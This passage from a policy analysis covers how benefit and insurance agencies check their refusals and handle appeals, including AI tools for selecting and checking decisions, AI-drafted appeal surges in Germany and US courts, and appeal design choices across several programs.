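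One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined. The court was still sending back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, and the board had not studied why.

In fiscal 2022, reviewers checked a sensibly sized sample of 1,779 drafts under the board's newer appeals process and found errors in 144, or 8.1%. GAO estimated from this that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions might have contained an error, although judges may have corrected some in time. But that range covers only sampling uncertainty. If the reviewers were missing five of every six defects, as the earlier comparison with the court suggests for inadequate reasoning, the true number would be far higher.

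The board has changed some of these practices. GAO's page for *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), updated since the audit, reports that more than one official has helped calculate the accuracy rate since January 2024. The board said in June 2024 that judges must now state in writing whether they accept the reviewers' criticism and are addressing the error. It has also talked to SSA about heat maps. But it rejected a recommendation to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, saying this could threaten their independence. As of October 2024, GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open.

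### Social Security's check before payment

SSA has a program that does change decisions. State agencies decide most disability claims at first, and federal law requires SSA to review at least half of their approvals of adult claims before it starts paying. SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* gives these results for fiscal 2024:

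| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 358,000 |
| Cases returned to the state for correction | 14,700 |
| Approvals expected to become refusals | 5,700 |
| Refusals expected to stand after all appeals | 3,200 |
| Estimated lifetime savings | $919 million |
| Cost, including appeals | $74 million |

The program saves about $12 for every dollar spent. It has more effect than the one at the veterans' board partly because a state agency has to act on a returned case, while a judge on the board could ignore a memo. SSA also has a stronger incentive to find errors because it can show Congress that doing so saves money, whereas finding errors only made the veterans' board look less accurate.

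About 2,500 of the 5,700 people who lose an approval (44%) will probably win it back on appeal. Some may win because they bring new evidence or their health gets worse, but SSA's reviewers probably also reverse some correct approvals. People wrongly denied this way who don't feel able to appeal would lose benefits they qualify for. The estimated savings would include those benefits, because SSA counts everyone whose denial stands.

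SSA's accuracy figures also depend on what counts as an error. According to the report, reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3% of approvals in the main disability insurance program but returned 4.4% of approvals for correction. Mistakes that didn't change the result apparently weren't counted as deficiencies.

The report covers only decisions in the claimant's favor, so it cannot show how many people the states wrongly refused. An agency could check refusals in the same way, but correcting the wrong ones would cost money instead of saving it. Checks also need staff who could otherwise process claims. GAO found that in 2016 SSA cut back two of its five quality reviews of judges' disability decisions because it moved employees to work on pending claims.

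### Software that chooses the files

AI can help reviewers find more errors in the same amount of time. SSA's inventory (2024) lists machine-learning models that pick out the disability decisions most likely to be wrong and send them for quality review. The models' title covers reviews of awards before payment and "targeted denial" reviews, so they can also help find false denials.

Suppose an agency issues 100,000 refusals, of which 5,000 are wrong, and has enough staff to reread 10,000. If the staff reread a random selection, they would find about 500 errors. If a model instead ranks the refusals by how likely they are to be wrong, and the top tenth contains 40% of the errors, the same staff could find 2,000 by rereading that tenth.

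The agency can't estimate its overall error rate from the refusals the model selects, because 20% of those are wrong, compared with 5% of all refusals. The other 3,000 errors are among the refusals the model didn't select, and if staff never check any of those, the agency won't learn what the model is missing. It should also check a random sample, much as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions mixes a control group into the benefit advances its model flags.

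### Software that reads the decisions

SSA has also used AI to look for mistakes in the text of judges' disability decisions. Its Insight software, which the agency began testing in 2017, can flag more than 30 kinds of possible error. Some are simple, such as citing a regulation that doesn't exist. Finding others requires comparing parts of a decision, such as when a judge rules that a claimant could do a certain job but also describes a limitation that would prevent it.

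*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the agency's inspector general, describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases. Analysts who review judges' decisions recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case when they used Insight and 0.7 when they didn't. Senior officials returned 12.6% of the Insight users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of the others. Insight users also finished 4.7 days sooner on average.

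These results are promising, but the analysts chose whether to use Insight. If the more careful analysts were more likely to try it, they might have done better work even without it. SSA could have settled this by randomly assigning cases to review with or without Insight. SSA also gave the software to hearing offices to help them avoid mistakes in new decisions, but it collected too little information to show whether this reduced remands.

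In another study, more than 86% of Insight's flags for two kinds of error were correct. That figure doesn't measure how many errors Insight missed. SSA also had not asked its own policy office whether the flags matched the rules.

Insight read only the draft decision, so it could not have helped the warehouse worker whose specialist's report was missing from an AI summary. A decision based on that summary could be internally consistent and still wrong. Ho and colleagues suggested in 2021 that tools that also examined the claimant's records could bring major improvements. Language models can now read long medical files, so it is practical to check every decision against the evidence.

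Staff would still have to review false alarms. Suppose an AI checker rereads all 100,000 refusals, catches 80% of the 5,000 wrong ones and flags 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 4,000 wrong refusals and 4,750 correct ones, so staff would have to read 8,750 files to correct 4,000 errors. They would correct twice as many errors as in the earlier example, with less work.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

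That result depends on the checker noticing what the first system missed. A second program that also averaged people's annual income would have confirmed every Robodebt debt. Ho and colleagues warn that staff who check each other's work may also settle on the same misunderstanding of a policy and approve each other's errors.

A model trained on past quality reviews can learn to miss the same kinds of errors that the reviewers missed. If the veterans' board had trained one on its attorneys' findings, the model would probably have learned to accept most of the inadequate reasoning that the court rejected.

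Shared mistakes can make the agency's figures look better, which managers could easily mistake for progress. Suppose the checker in the last example uses the same faulty summaries as the first system and therefore catches only 40% of the errors, or 2,000. Staff have 6,750 flagged files to read instead of 8,750. If the agency counts only the errors that staff confirm, its reported error rate falls from 4% to 2%, although 5% of its refusals are still wrong.

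The agency can find the problem by sampling the refusals that the checker did not flag. Of these 93,250 refusals, 3,000 (3.2%) are wrong. Staff could estimate that share to within one percentage point by checking about 1,200 randomly chosen unflagged refusals against the original records.

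## What happens when AI makes appealing cheap?

The language models that can check an agency's refusals can also write appeals for the people it refused. Four hours of work at $20 an hour wasn't worthwhile for the patient with a 50% chance of saving $136, but she will challenge the denied claim if an AI tool cuts the work to one hour. If the tool cuts it to half an hour, even someone with a 10% chance of saving that amount will appeal.

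Falling costs therefore bring in strong cases first and weak ones later, so the decision to appeal becomes a weaker sign of an error.

### Eighty-four suspected surges

In August 2026, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, reported a search for AI-driven surges in 12 countries. They used a language model to find candidate services and checked the cases by hand. Of 2,288 candidates, they kept 84, spread over 11 of the countries. Each had to meet three conditions:

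- AI could plausibly make that particular service cheaper to use;
- demand had changed in a way that fits this explanation;
- the government body itself, or a reputable outside source, had attributed the change to AI.

Some of the 84 cases are waves of public comments or requests for government records rather than appeals. Courts and other legal services are the largest group, with 19 cases. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write legal-sounding text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%.

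The researchers don't claim that AI caused the surges, or that their count shows how common surges are. Only 25 cases include figures on volume, and in some of those, volume began rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The third condition also depends on what officials notice. They may blame AI for a rise with other causes, or overlook AI text that reads like a person's.

### German benefits and Dutch house values

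A surge in cases can easily look bigger than it is, as in Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about welfare, pensions and health insurance. Schmitz and colleagues write that some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI. But according to NRV (2026), an association of German judges, the 55% covers only North Rhine-Westphalia's urgent cases, in which claimants ask for a quick provisional order. According to JM NRW (2026), the state's justice ministry, ordinary suits there rose by 9.3%, to 66,308, which is fewer than in any year from 2016 to 2021.

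The growth continued in 2026. Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) cites figures from advocacy groups on challenges to job centers, which pay basic welfare. From January to July, requests for internal review rose 31% from a year earlier, suits 19% and urgent court cases 125%. The filings can also be very long. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) mentions statements of claim of up to 300 pages in Saxony, and Schmitz and colleagues found some German submissions of more than 4,000 pages.

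It is uncertain how much of this is due to AI. Sozialgericht Duisburg, one of the courts, attributes the jump in urgent cases in late 2025 largely to AI in its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). But claimants don't label their AI text, so judges must guess from the style, and the federal government said in a 2026 Bundestag document that it had no concrete findings of a current increase in AI-written filings. In Hesse, where cases rose by almost 20% in 2025, Hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit (2026) points to economic strain and the cost of living. The advocacy groups blame harsher decisions by job centers. These explanations can all be true, since someone who has just lost their income has more reason to go to court, and a chatbot makes it easier.

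Dutch municipalities value every home each year for tax, and owners can object. *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), by the regulator, the Waarderingskamer, shows that objections have fallen by two-thirds since 2023, although Schmitz and colleagues list them among their more serious cases. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

| Year | Homes under objection | Through no-win-no-fee agents | Without such agents |
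|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 685,000 | 305,000 | 380,000 |
| 2024 | 355,000 | 188,000 | 167,000 |
| 2025 | 286,000 | 154,000 | 132,000 |
| 2026 | 220,000 | 36,000 | 184,000 |

The regulator attributes the drop in objections to measures against the agents, companies that object on owners' behalf and make their money from the costs they recover. Agents' objections fell sharply in 2026, even though home values had risen by an average of 10.6%. Objections filed without an agent rose by about 39% that year. Some of those owners may have replaced an agent with a chatbot, or the higher valuations may have annoyed them. Either way, the change in who could profit from objections affected the total far more than AI did.

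### Americans who sue without a lawyer

US federal courts provide better data on results, although most of their civil cases are new lawsuits, not appeals against an agency. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million cases filed from fiscal 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterward. These plaintiffs went from filing an average of 4,152 cases per quarter to 6,423, while cases with lawyers fell by only 3%, so most of the added plaintiffs probably hadn't given up a lawyer to use AI.

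Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from two large categories, one of which was civil rights. The method flags complaints that score high on a combination of even sentence length, words that AI overuses and varied vocabulary. Some complaints scored high before ChatGPT existed, so the study counts only the increase, which was 13.9% of complaints written without a standard court form.

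Complaints flagged as AI-written looked more professional, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.40 in the others, but they did no better in court. Among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the rest. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others, but the flagged group had only three wins in 47 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Many recent cases are still open. The flag also misses people who used AI for advice and wrote the complaint themselves, so it may mostly identify those who pasted in AI text without much editing.

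About 79% of flagged complaints came from someone who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of other complaints, so the new plaintiffs were not mainly people who sue habitually. They weren't mainly the poorest either, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. In Social Security cases, the category closest to a benefits appeal, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points.

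Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise in self-representation. They also ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged AI text in 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026, and wrongly flagged one of 800 older documents. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries per court in their first six months than before ChatGPT, so courts had more motions, responses and orders to handle.

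Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the rise in self-representation began in 2021, when household debt was also growing, so more people faced lawsuits without being able to afford a lawyer. Debt would explain a rise in self-represented defendants, but Shah and Levy found that the number of those defendants fell while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled. The response has a stronger point about 2025, when federal agencies cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving more people to sue for themselves. Shah and Levy acknowledge that they can't prove AI caused the increase.

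### Tools that write to insurers

AI can also draft an appeal to a health insurer, and *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) encourages patients to use it that way. There seems to be no independent count of who uses such tools or how often their letters succeed. Insurers report how many refusals they reverse, but not who or what wrote the appeal. For now, only the companies that sell these tools can publish success rates for them.

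An advertised success rate means little without a comparison. Suppose a company advertises that 80% of its customers win their appeals. Medicare Advantage plans reversed 80.7% of appealed refusals in 2024, so customers in those plans would be doing no better than average. Large insurers reversed 43% in HealthCare.gov plans in 2025, so 80% would be impressive there, unless the company turned away weak cases or counted only customers who reported back.

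A tool could still help many people by getting more of them to appeal, even if it didn't improve anyone's odds of winning. There were about 470,000 Medicare Advantage appeals in 2024. If AI doubled that number and only half of the new appeals succeeded, plans would reverse about 235,000 more refusals each year.

### Do wronged people get heard, or crowded out?

These surges may mean that people who were wrongly refused, and who once gave up, now get a hearing. In 2025, about one in three completed suits against German job centers led to a full or partial correction, according to Sell. But weak and inaccurate filings may also bury the strong ones. The president of Germany's highest social court told Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, that AI-driven urgent cases could block the courts. The *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) of another German court, the Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen,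 describes AI filings as often long, general and poorly connected to the facts. In the United States, judges warned or sanctioned plaintiffs in more than a dozen employment suits over fake or misstated precedents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. The article also quotes an observer who has seen pleadings improve.

Both can happen at once, and the result depends on how many cases the reviewers can handle. Suppose an agency issues 10,000 refusals, of which 1,000 are wrong. People appeal 20% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones, and the agency has just enough staff to decide the resulting 650 appeals. AI then raises those shares to 40% and 20%. The agency now receives 2,200 appeals, including 400 from people it wrongly refused, up from 200. If it can still decide only 650 and takes them in random order, it will reach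 about 118 of those 400 people, fewer than the 200 it reached before. It would have to decide 1,100 appeals to reach 200 again.

The available figures don't yet show much crowding out. In Duisburg, the average case took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8, although the backlog grew by 4.4%. Shah and Levy found that cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs were finishing about as fast as before the pandemic. These plaintiffs settled 23% of the cases resolved within six months, up from 20%, and their settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Outright wins stayed below 1%.

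In Saxony, claimants won at least part of what they wanted in 24.42% of urgent rulings in 2025, down from 26.05%, according to Medienservice Sachsen. If the number of rulings rose by more than 7%, more people won despite the lower rate. But most of these figures end in 2025, before the number of urgent cases against job centers doubled.

Better data could separate the two readings:

- Successful appeals per 1,000 refusals would rise if more wronged people were getting through, even if the reversal rate fell. Counting per refusal also allows for agencies that have started refusing more people.
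- Waiting times for strong cases, including those still undecided, would show crowding out.
- Reviewers could reread a random sample of appeals, with and without AI help, to compare their merits and accuracy.
- Surveys could ask appellants about their income, whether they had appealed before and how they used AI.

An experiment would be more convincing. An insurer could put a link to a free drafting tool in a random half of its refusal letters. Suppose 1,000 people without the link file 100 appeals and win 40, while 1,000 people with it file 250 and win 85. The tool produced 150 extra appeals and 45 extra wins, so the extra appeals succeeded 30% of the time. If that rate were close to zero, the pessimistic reading would be right about this tool.

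### When a quick look comes first

An overloaded reviewer could look briefly at each appeal and give a full review only to the promising ones. Shavell worked out in 2010 when this is worthwhile. In his example, a full appeal costs everyone involved a total of $100,000, a brief look costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. After the brief look, the reviewer knows whether the appeal has a 10% or a 90% chance of success.

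An appeal with a 10% chance is worth $25,000, so it should stop there. One with a 90% chance is worth $225,000, which leaves $125,000 after the cost of the full appeal. If q is the chance of success before anyone looks, the probability of good news must be (q − 0.1) / 0.8 for the averages to match. The net values are then:

Full appeal at once = $250,000 × q − $100,000

Look first = $125,000 × (q − 0.1) / 0.8 − cost of the look

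Looking first is the best option when q is between about 23% and 69%. Below that range the case should end, and above it an immediate full appeal is better, because the look would usually lead to one anyway. If AI cut the cost of the look to $2,000, the range would widen to between about 11% and 88%.

| Chance of success | Full appeal at once | $20,000 look first | $2,000 look first |
|---|---|---|---|
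| 15% | −$62,500 | −$12,188 | $5,813 |
| 30% | −$25,000 | $11,250 | $29,250 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $42,500 | $60,500 |
| 80% | $100,000 | $89,375 | $107,375 |
| 89% | $122,500 | $103,438 | $121,438 |

The ranges depend only on the ratios between the amounts, so they also apply to a benefits appeal that costs $1,000 and is worth $2,500, when a look costs $200 or $20.

The wider range assumes that the cheap look is as accurate as the expensive one. If the $2,000 look can only sort appeals into those with a 30% chance of winning and those with a 70% chance, looking first at an appeal that starts at 50% is worth $35,500. That is less than the $42,500 from the accurate look, even though the accurate look costs ten times as much. But even the accurate look stops 50 of every 100 appeals that start at 50%, and five of those 50 would have won. If AI does the looking and nobody checks its results, the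 AI makes the final decision for those five people.

Shavell's model also shows why cheap drafting strains the system. If the appellant pays $40,000 of the $100,000 total cost and gains the full $250,000 from winning, appealing is worthwhile for the appellant when the chance of success is above 16%, but a full appeal is worth its total cost only above 40%. If AI cut the appellant's share to $4,000 and nobody else's costs changed, appealing would be worthwhile for the appellant above 1.6%. In theory, a fee equal to everyone else's costs would lead appellants to appeal only when the appeal is worth its total cost.

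### Whom each response keeps out

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added obstacles for users in 14 and redesigned part of the service in 13. The researchers expect obstacles to stop most surges, because they have worked before and are quick to introduce, but also to disadvantage poorer people and those who struggle with technology. The table shows how five possible responses could affect these groups.

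| Response | Whom it may exclude | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | People with little money, or little hope of winning | Long filings |
| Page limit | People with complicated cases or no help with editing | Large numbers of short filings |
| Identity check | People without documents or a digital ID | Long or weak filings by real people |
| More staff | Nobody, if there is enough money | The surge itself |
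| AI triage | People whose good case looks weak to the model | Mistakes that the triage model shares with the original decision |

Fees are the most immediate prospect in Germany. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) reported in November that urgent cases at the social courts had risen by 47% and that a fee was planned. State justice ministers have called for action against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", according to taz. A fee would work poorly for welfare claimants, who often seek urgent orders because they have no money, though it suits Shavell's appellants, who know their chances and can pay. If the Saxon success rate is typical, about a quarter of the people paying the fee would be at least partly right. The state could refund the winners or exempt the poor, but a refund comes too late for someone who can't pay in advance, and claiming an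 exemption usually means filling in another form.

Page limits and identity checks are narrower remedies. A chatbot can shorten its text, so a page limit might be hardest on people who write without a chatbot. Identity checks let an agency cap the number of filings per person, which would stop one person or company from sending thousands. But most of the surges seem to come from ordinary people acting in good faith.

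Hiring more reviewers would exclude the fewest people, but the agency in the example above would need more than three times as many. The judges' association in Saxony-Anhalt would rather have professional AI tools to deal with filings that run to hundreds of pages, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Sachsen-Anhalts Richterbund will KI-generierte Schriftsätze von Bürgern mit KI kontern* (2026). For civil courts, Justizministerkonferenz's *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (2026) recommends AI for organizing files and setting out the parties' arguments side by side. These uses are safer than letting AI reject cases, but a summary of a 300-page filing can omit the one page that matters, as in the warehouse worker's case.

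NRV proposes an easy digital route into the social courts, with assistance for claimants. Claimants could use a guided form to enter the decision they are challenging, the disputed fact and their evidence, so they wouldn't need a chatbot to write 300 pages of legal argument. People without internet access would still need in-person help.

Job centers could also reduce the number of appeals by making fewer mistakes. They received about half a million requests for internal review in 2025, and between a quarter and a third of completed reviews led to a correction. Errors or omissions by the job center were decisive in 51% of those corrections. If the centers completed about as many reviews as people requested, they could have avoided roughly 64,000 to 85,000 successful challenges that year by getting the first decision right.

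## Which design choices change who appeals and what gets corrected?

Even if the job centers made fewer mistakes, they would still wrongly refuse some people, and the appeal rules affect how many of those refusals get corrected. Lawmakers decide, for example, whether a case goes to an outside reviewer automatically, whether payments continue while it is pending, and what the reviewer can change. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from programs where people made the decisions or where AI's role is undisclosed.

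### Who has to ask for the outside review?

If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an outside medical reviewer, but patients in Medicaid plans have to request any further review themselves. Many states offer them only a hearing, not a medical review. HHS Office of Inspector General's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) compares Medicare Advantage with 115 Medicaid plans in 37 states. The table gives the 2019 figures, with the Medicare Advantage appeal rate taken from KFF.

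| | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| Refusals appealed to the plan | 7.5% | 11% |
| Appealed refusals the plan reversed | 82% | 36% |
| Upheld refusals that went to outside medical review | All | 5%, where states offered it |
| Cases the outside reviewer reversed | 9% | 46% |

The inspector general suggested that automatic review may have a "sentinel effect", meaning that plans check refusals more carefully at the first appeal because an outside reviewer will see any refusal they uphold. That would help explain why the outside reviewer reversed so few Medicare Advantage cases.

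Other differences could produce the same gap. Medicaid plans refused a larger share of requests, and the two programs cover different patients and services. Companies also behave differently, and automatic review can't explain why UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed Medicaid refusals in KFF's 2025 figures.

Comparing one company's plans in different markets removes some of these differences. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 54% in HealthCare.gov plans and no more than 48% in Medicaid, which fits the inspector general's suggestion. A state could test that suggestion properly by making outside review automatic for some services, then comparing how first-level reversals changed for those services and for the others.

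Automatic referral would also bring more cases to the outside reviewer. Of 1,000 Medicaid refusals, patients appeal about 110, and plans uphold about 70 of those. If patients take 5% of the 70 to outside review, three or four cases get there and the reviewer reverses about two. If all 70 went, the reviewer would reverse about 32 at the Medicaid reversal rate or six at the Medicare Advantage rate. The true number may be closer to six, because patients who ask for a review probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

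MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, recommends in *Denials and Appeals in Medicaid Managed Care* (2024) that every state offer outside medical review, generally at the patient's request. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that this would add less than $500 million to federal spending over ten years. The inspector general wanted automatic review, which would cost more. As a compromise, MACPAC would let states make review automatic for critical services or especially vulnerable patients.

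### What if someone reviewed every refusal?

Automatic referral does not help the 890 Medicaid patients in that example who never appealed to the plan. An agency could instead review refusals without waiting for anyone to object.

The insurer in the earlier example issued 1,000 denials, 300 of them wrong. When its reviewer checks denials, they reverse 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. People appeal 60 of the wrong denials and 35 of the right ones. The insurer could review only those 95, add another 200 that software marks as likely errors, or review all 1,000. Suppose half of those 200 denials are wrong.

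| Denials reviewed | Errors corrected | Right denials wrongly reversed | Wrong denials left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, on request | 54 | about 4 | 246 |
| 295, on request or chosen by software | 144 | about 14 | 156 |
| All 1,000 | 270 | 70 | 30 |

Reviewing every decision corrects five times as many errors as waiting for appeals, but takes more than ten times as many reviews. If each review costs $400, waiting for appeals costs $38,000, the middle option costs $118,000, and reviewing every decision costs $400,000.

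If e is the share of denials that are wrong, reviewing everything removes more errors than it adds only when

0.9 × e > 0.1 × (1 − e)

which means that e must be above 10%. If 13% were wrong, as in the 2019 sample of Medicare Advantage refusals, reviewing 1,000 would correct 117 and wrongly reverse 87. An agency might reasonably count a false denial as worse than a false grant. If it counted one as three times as bad, the minimum would fall to about 3.6%.

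### An extra stage inside the agency

Since 2013, Britain has required people to ask the benefits department for a "mandatory reconsideration" of most benefit decisions before they can appeal to a tribunal. Appeals fell steeply after the change. The department may have corrected more errors itself, but claimants may also have given up after a second refusal. Fewer people were having their fitness for work reassessed at the time, which would have reduced appeals too.

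When tribunal appeals fall, the number of corrected errors can rise or fall. Suppose 200 people used to appeal directly to a tribunal. Of these, 120 had been wrongly refused, and the tribunal corrected 90% of those errors, or 108. Now all 200 must first ask the department to reconsider. It corrects 40 of the errors and upholds the other 160 refusals. If half of those 160 people give up, 80 reach the tribunal, including 40 who were wrongly refused, and the tribunal corrects 36 of those errors. Tribunal appeals have fallen by 60%, and total corrections have dropped from 108 to 76. If nobody had given up, total corrections would have risen to 112.

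Few Medicaid patients continue after losing an internal appeal. When plans upheld a refusal, patients took it to a state hearing only 2% of the time, although hearings reversed 38% of the cases they decided, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Some patients may have accepted the plan's reasons, so the internal stage didn't necessarily cause all of the dropout.

American disability benefits offer a better comparison because some states had no reconsideration stage for years, so claimants there went straight from the first refusal to a judge. Researchers could compare how many people in each group of states eventually received benefits and how long they waited. An agency that wants a fast internal check without claimants dropping out after it could copy Medicare Advantage and forward every refusal it upholds to an independent reviewer.

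### Three routes for veterans

Since 2019, American veterans who disagree with a benefits decision have been able to choose among three routes, or "lanes". They can file a supplemental claim, which lets them add new evidence. They can request a higher-level review, in which a more senior official decides the case afresh but can't consider new evidence. Or they can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026) collects the results. Hennings is a former judge on the board who now works for a law firm that represents veterans.

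| Fiscal 2025 | Supplemental claim | Higher-level review |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 685,669 | 283,975 |
| At least partly granted | 48.2% | 24.2% |
| Completed within 125 days | 69.7% | 97.8% |

If a file lacks a medical opinion, only a supplemental claim can add one, so the higher grant rate for supplemental claims doesn't mean that their reviewers are more generous.

The warehouse worker whose AI summary left out her specialist's report might struggle to choose between a review of the existing records and an appeal that accepts new evidence. If the agency already had the report, a senior official who opened her records could correct the error quickly. If her doctor never sent it, that review would fail, and she may not be able to tell from her letter whether the agency had it. A single route that accepts new evidence would spare her the choice, though veterans wait longer on average in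 the lane that allows new evidence.

Supplemental claims have grown nearly fourteenfold since fiscal 2019, but this doesn't show that having a choice made veterans more likely to appeal. The system was only months old in 2019, and a 2022 law added many claims about exposure to toxic substances. The agency also counts a case as a new supplemental claim when the board sends it back for more work, so some cases are counted more than once.

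A new claim with its own 125-day target also opens when a higher-level reviewer finds that the agency failed to help gather evidence. A veteran could wait 240 days for an answer while the agency records two on-time decisions. Hennings reports that the department's inspector general has recommended publishing the combined wait.

The board lets veterans choose a hearing, written evidence or a review of the existing file. In fiscal 2025 it wholly or partly allowed 40% of appeals in the hearing group, 41% of those with written evidence and 34% of those on the existing file. Appeals in the hearing group took an average of 1,089 days in the most recent figures Hennings gives, compared with 866 for reviews of the file. He thinks veterans with stronger cases choose hearings, so the hearings themselves add little. That is plausible, but the department doesn't publish outcomes by whether the veteran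 had a representative, which would help test it.

### Help before the first decision

Most Americans who take a disability claim to a judge have a lawyer or other representative, but far fewer have one when they first apply. *Legal Representation in Disability Claims* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2023) examines the effect of having a representative from the start. State examiners made the first decisions, and the study does not concern AI.

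The researchers used a change in law firms' business, because representatives choose their cases and simply comparing people with and without them would be misleading. Judges approved 79% of claims at hearings in 2008 but 55% in 2017. This reduced the income of firms that were paid only for winning, and some looked for clients among first-time applicants. People were more likely to get early help if they lived where these firms had a larger share of the hearing business.

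Hoynes and colleagues used that difference to estimate the effect of representation. The method works only if the firms' share affected new claims solely by making representation more likely. They tested this assumption in several ways, but no test can fully prove it.

For applicants who got a representative because of these local differences, early help:

- raised the chance of an award at the first decision by 23 percentage points, compared with an average of 32%;
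- cut the chance of an appeal to a judge by 45 points;
- made no detectable difference to the chance of eventually getting benefits;
- shortened the whole process by 316 days.

Among 1,000 such applicants, early help would lead to 230 more awards at the first decision and 450 fewer appeals, but about the same number would receive benefits in the end. Early help mostly gave benefits sooner to people who would otherwise have won on appeal, and discouraged appeals that would have failed.

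Most of the extra early awards went to people whose medical conditions qualify automatically, and people with mental impairments benefited in particular. Claimants with back pain gained little, so a representative might not have helped the warehouse worker much at this stage.

Representatives usually receive a fee only if the claimant wins back pay. Hoynes and colleagues think this is probably why too few applicants have help early. An agency could pay a fixed fee instead, but it would also pay for help with weak claims that representatives now turn down.

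In veterans' cases, by contrast, lawyers generally can't join until after the first decision, and Hennings argues that this pushes corrections into the later stages. The disability study supports his point about timing, but it gives no reason to expect that more veterans would win in the end if lawyers could join earlier.

### Ten days to keep a service

People who already receive a benefit can lose it while they wait for an appeal. When a Medicaid plan cuts a service it had authorized, patients can keep the service during the appeal if they ask within 10 days of the date on the notice, or before the cut takes effect if that is later. They have 60 days to appeal, so someone can appeal in time and still lose the service for months.

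In interviews for MACPAC, advocates and others said that notices often arrived a week or more after the postmark, which would leave patients three days or less to ask to keep a service during their appeal. Many patients in MACPAC's focus groups didn't know they could keep it. Others worried about having to repay the cost if they lost, although some officials and advocates had never heard of a plan demanding repayment. States don't have to record how many people use this protection, so nobody knows how often these problems stop people from using it.

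In theory, the risk of repayment discourages weak appeals more than strong ones. Suppose a service costs $1,000 a month and the appeal takes three months. Someone with a 90% chance of winning has an expected debt of $300, while someone with a 10% chance has an expected debt of $2,700. But a person with no savings may be unable to risk a $3,000 bill even with a strong case.

If the agency drops the repayment rule, it has to pay for continued services for some people it was right to cut off. Suppose it ends the service for 1,000 people, 700 of them rightly, and appeals come from 60 people who were wrongly cut off and 35 who were rightly cut off. Continuing the service for all 95 for three months costs $285,000, including $105,000 for the 35. If the promise of three more months persuaded all 700 to appeal, their share would be $2.1 million. The *Mathews* majority worried about this, and a trial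 that varied the repayment rule could show how many people would appeal for that reason.

Continued payments don't help people when an agency refuses their first application, because they have no payments to continue. The warehouse worker would need a separate hardship payment.

No study seems to isolate the effect of a longer deadline on appeals. MACPAC recommends extending the 10-day limit and letting patients choose to get notices electronically as well as by mail. An agency could test a longer limit cheaply by giving it to a random half of recipients.

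### Can the reviewer change the result?

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Under a new way of planning intended to begin in mid-2026, staff approve a total budget using a needs assessment and a calculation method set out in rules. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) says people can still request an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal.

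The steps are the same as before, but the tribunal may have less power. Officials confirmed to a Senate committee that most NDIS participants would no longer be able to appeal their total funding to an outside body (Lyons, 2025, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*). According to a staff briefing reported by Guardian Australia, the tribunal could send a plan back for another assessment but could not change it or restore funding.

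Suppose a woman's need for help at night is missed in an assessment, and she gets A$60,000 a year instead of A$90,000. A tribunal with full powers could correct the mistake and award the higher amount. If the tribunal can only order another assessment, a new assessor may ask the same questions and miss the same need.

Veterans' appeals suggest that sending cases back is a weak remedy. Research that Hennings cites found that when the court returned a case to the board for inadequate reasoning, the board often reached the same result with a better explanation.

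One reason to limit the tribunal is that if its members set budgets by their own judgment, two people with the same needs could get different amounts. The tribunal could avoid this by correcting the facts and then applying the agency's calculation method.

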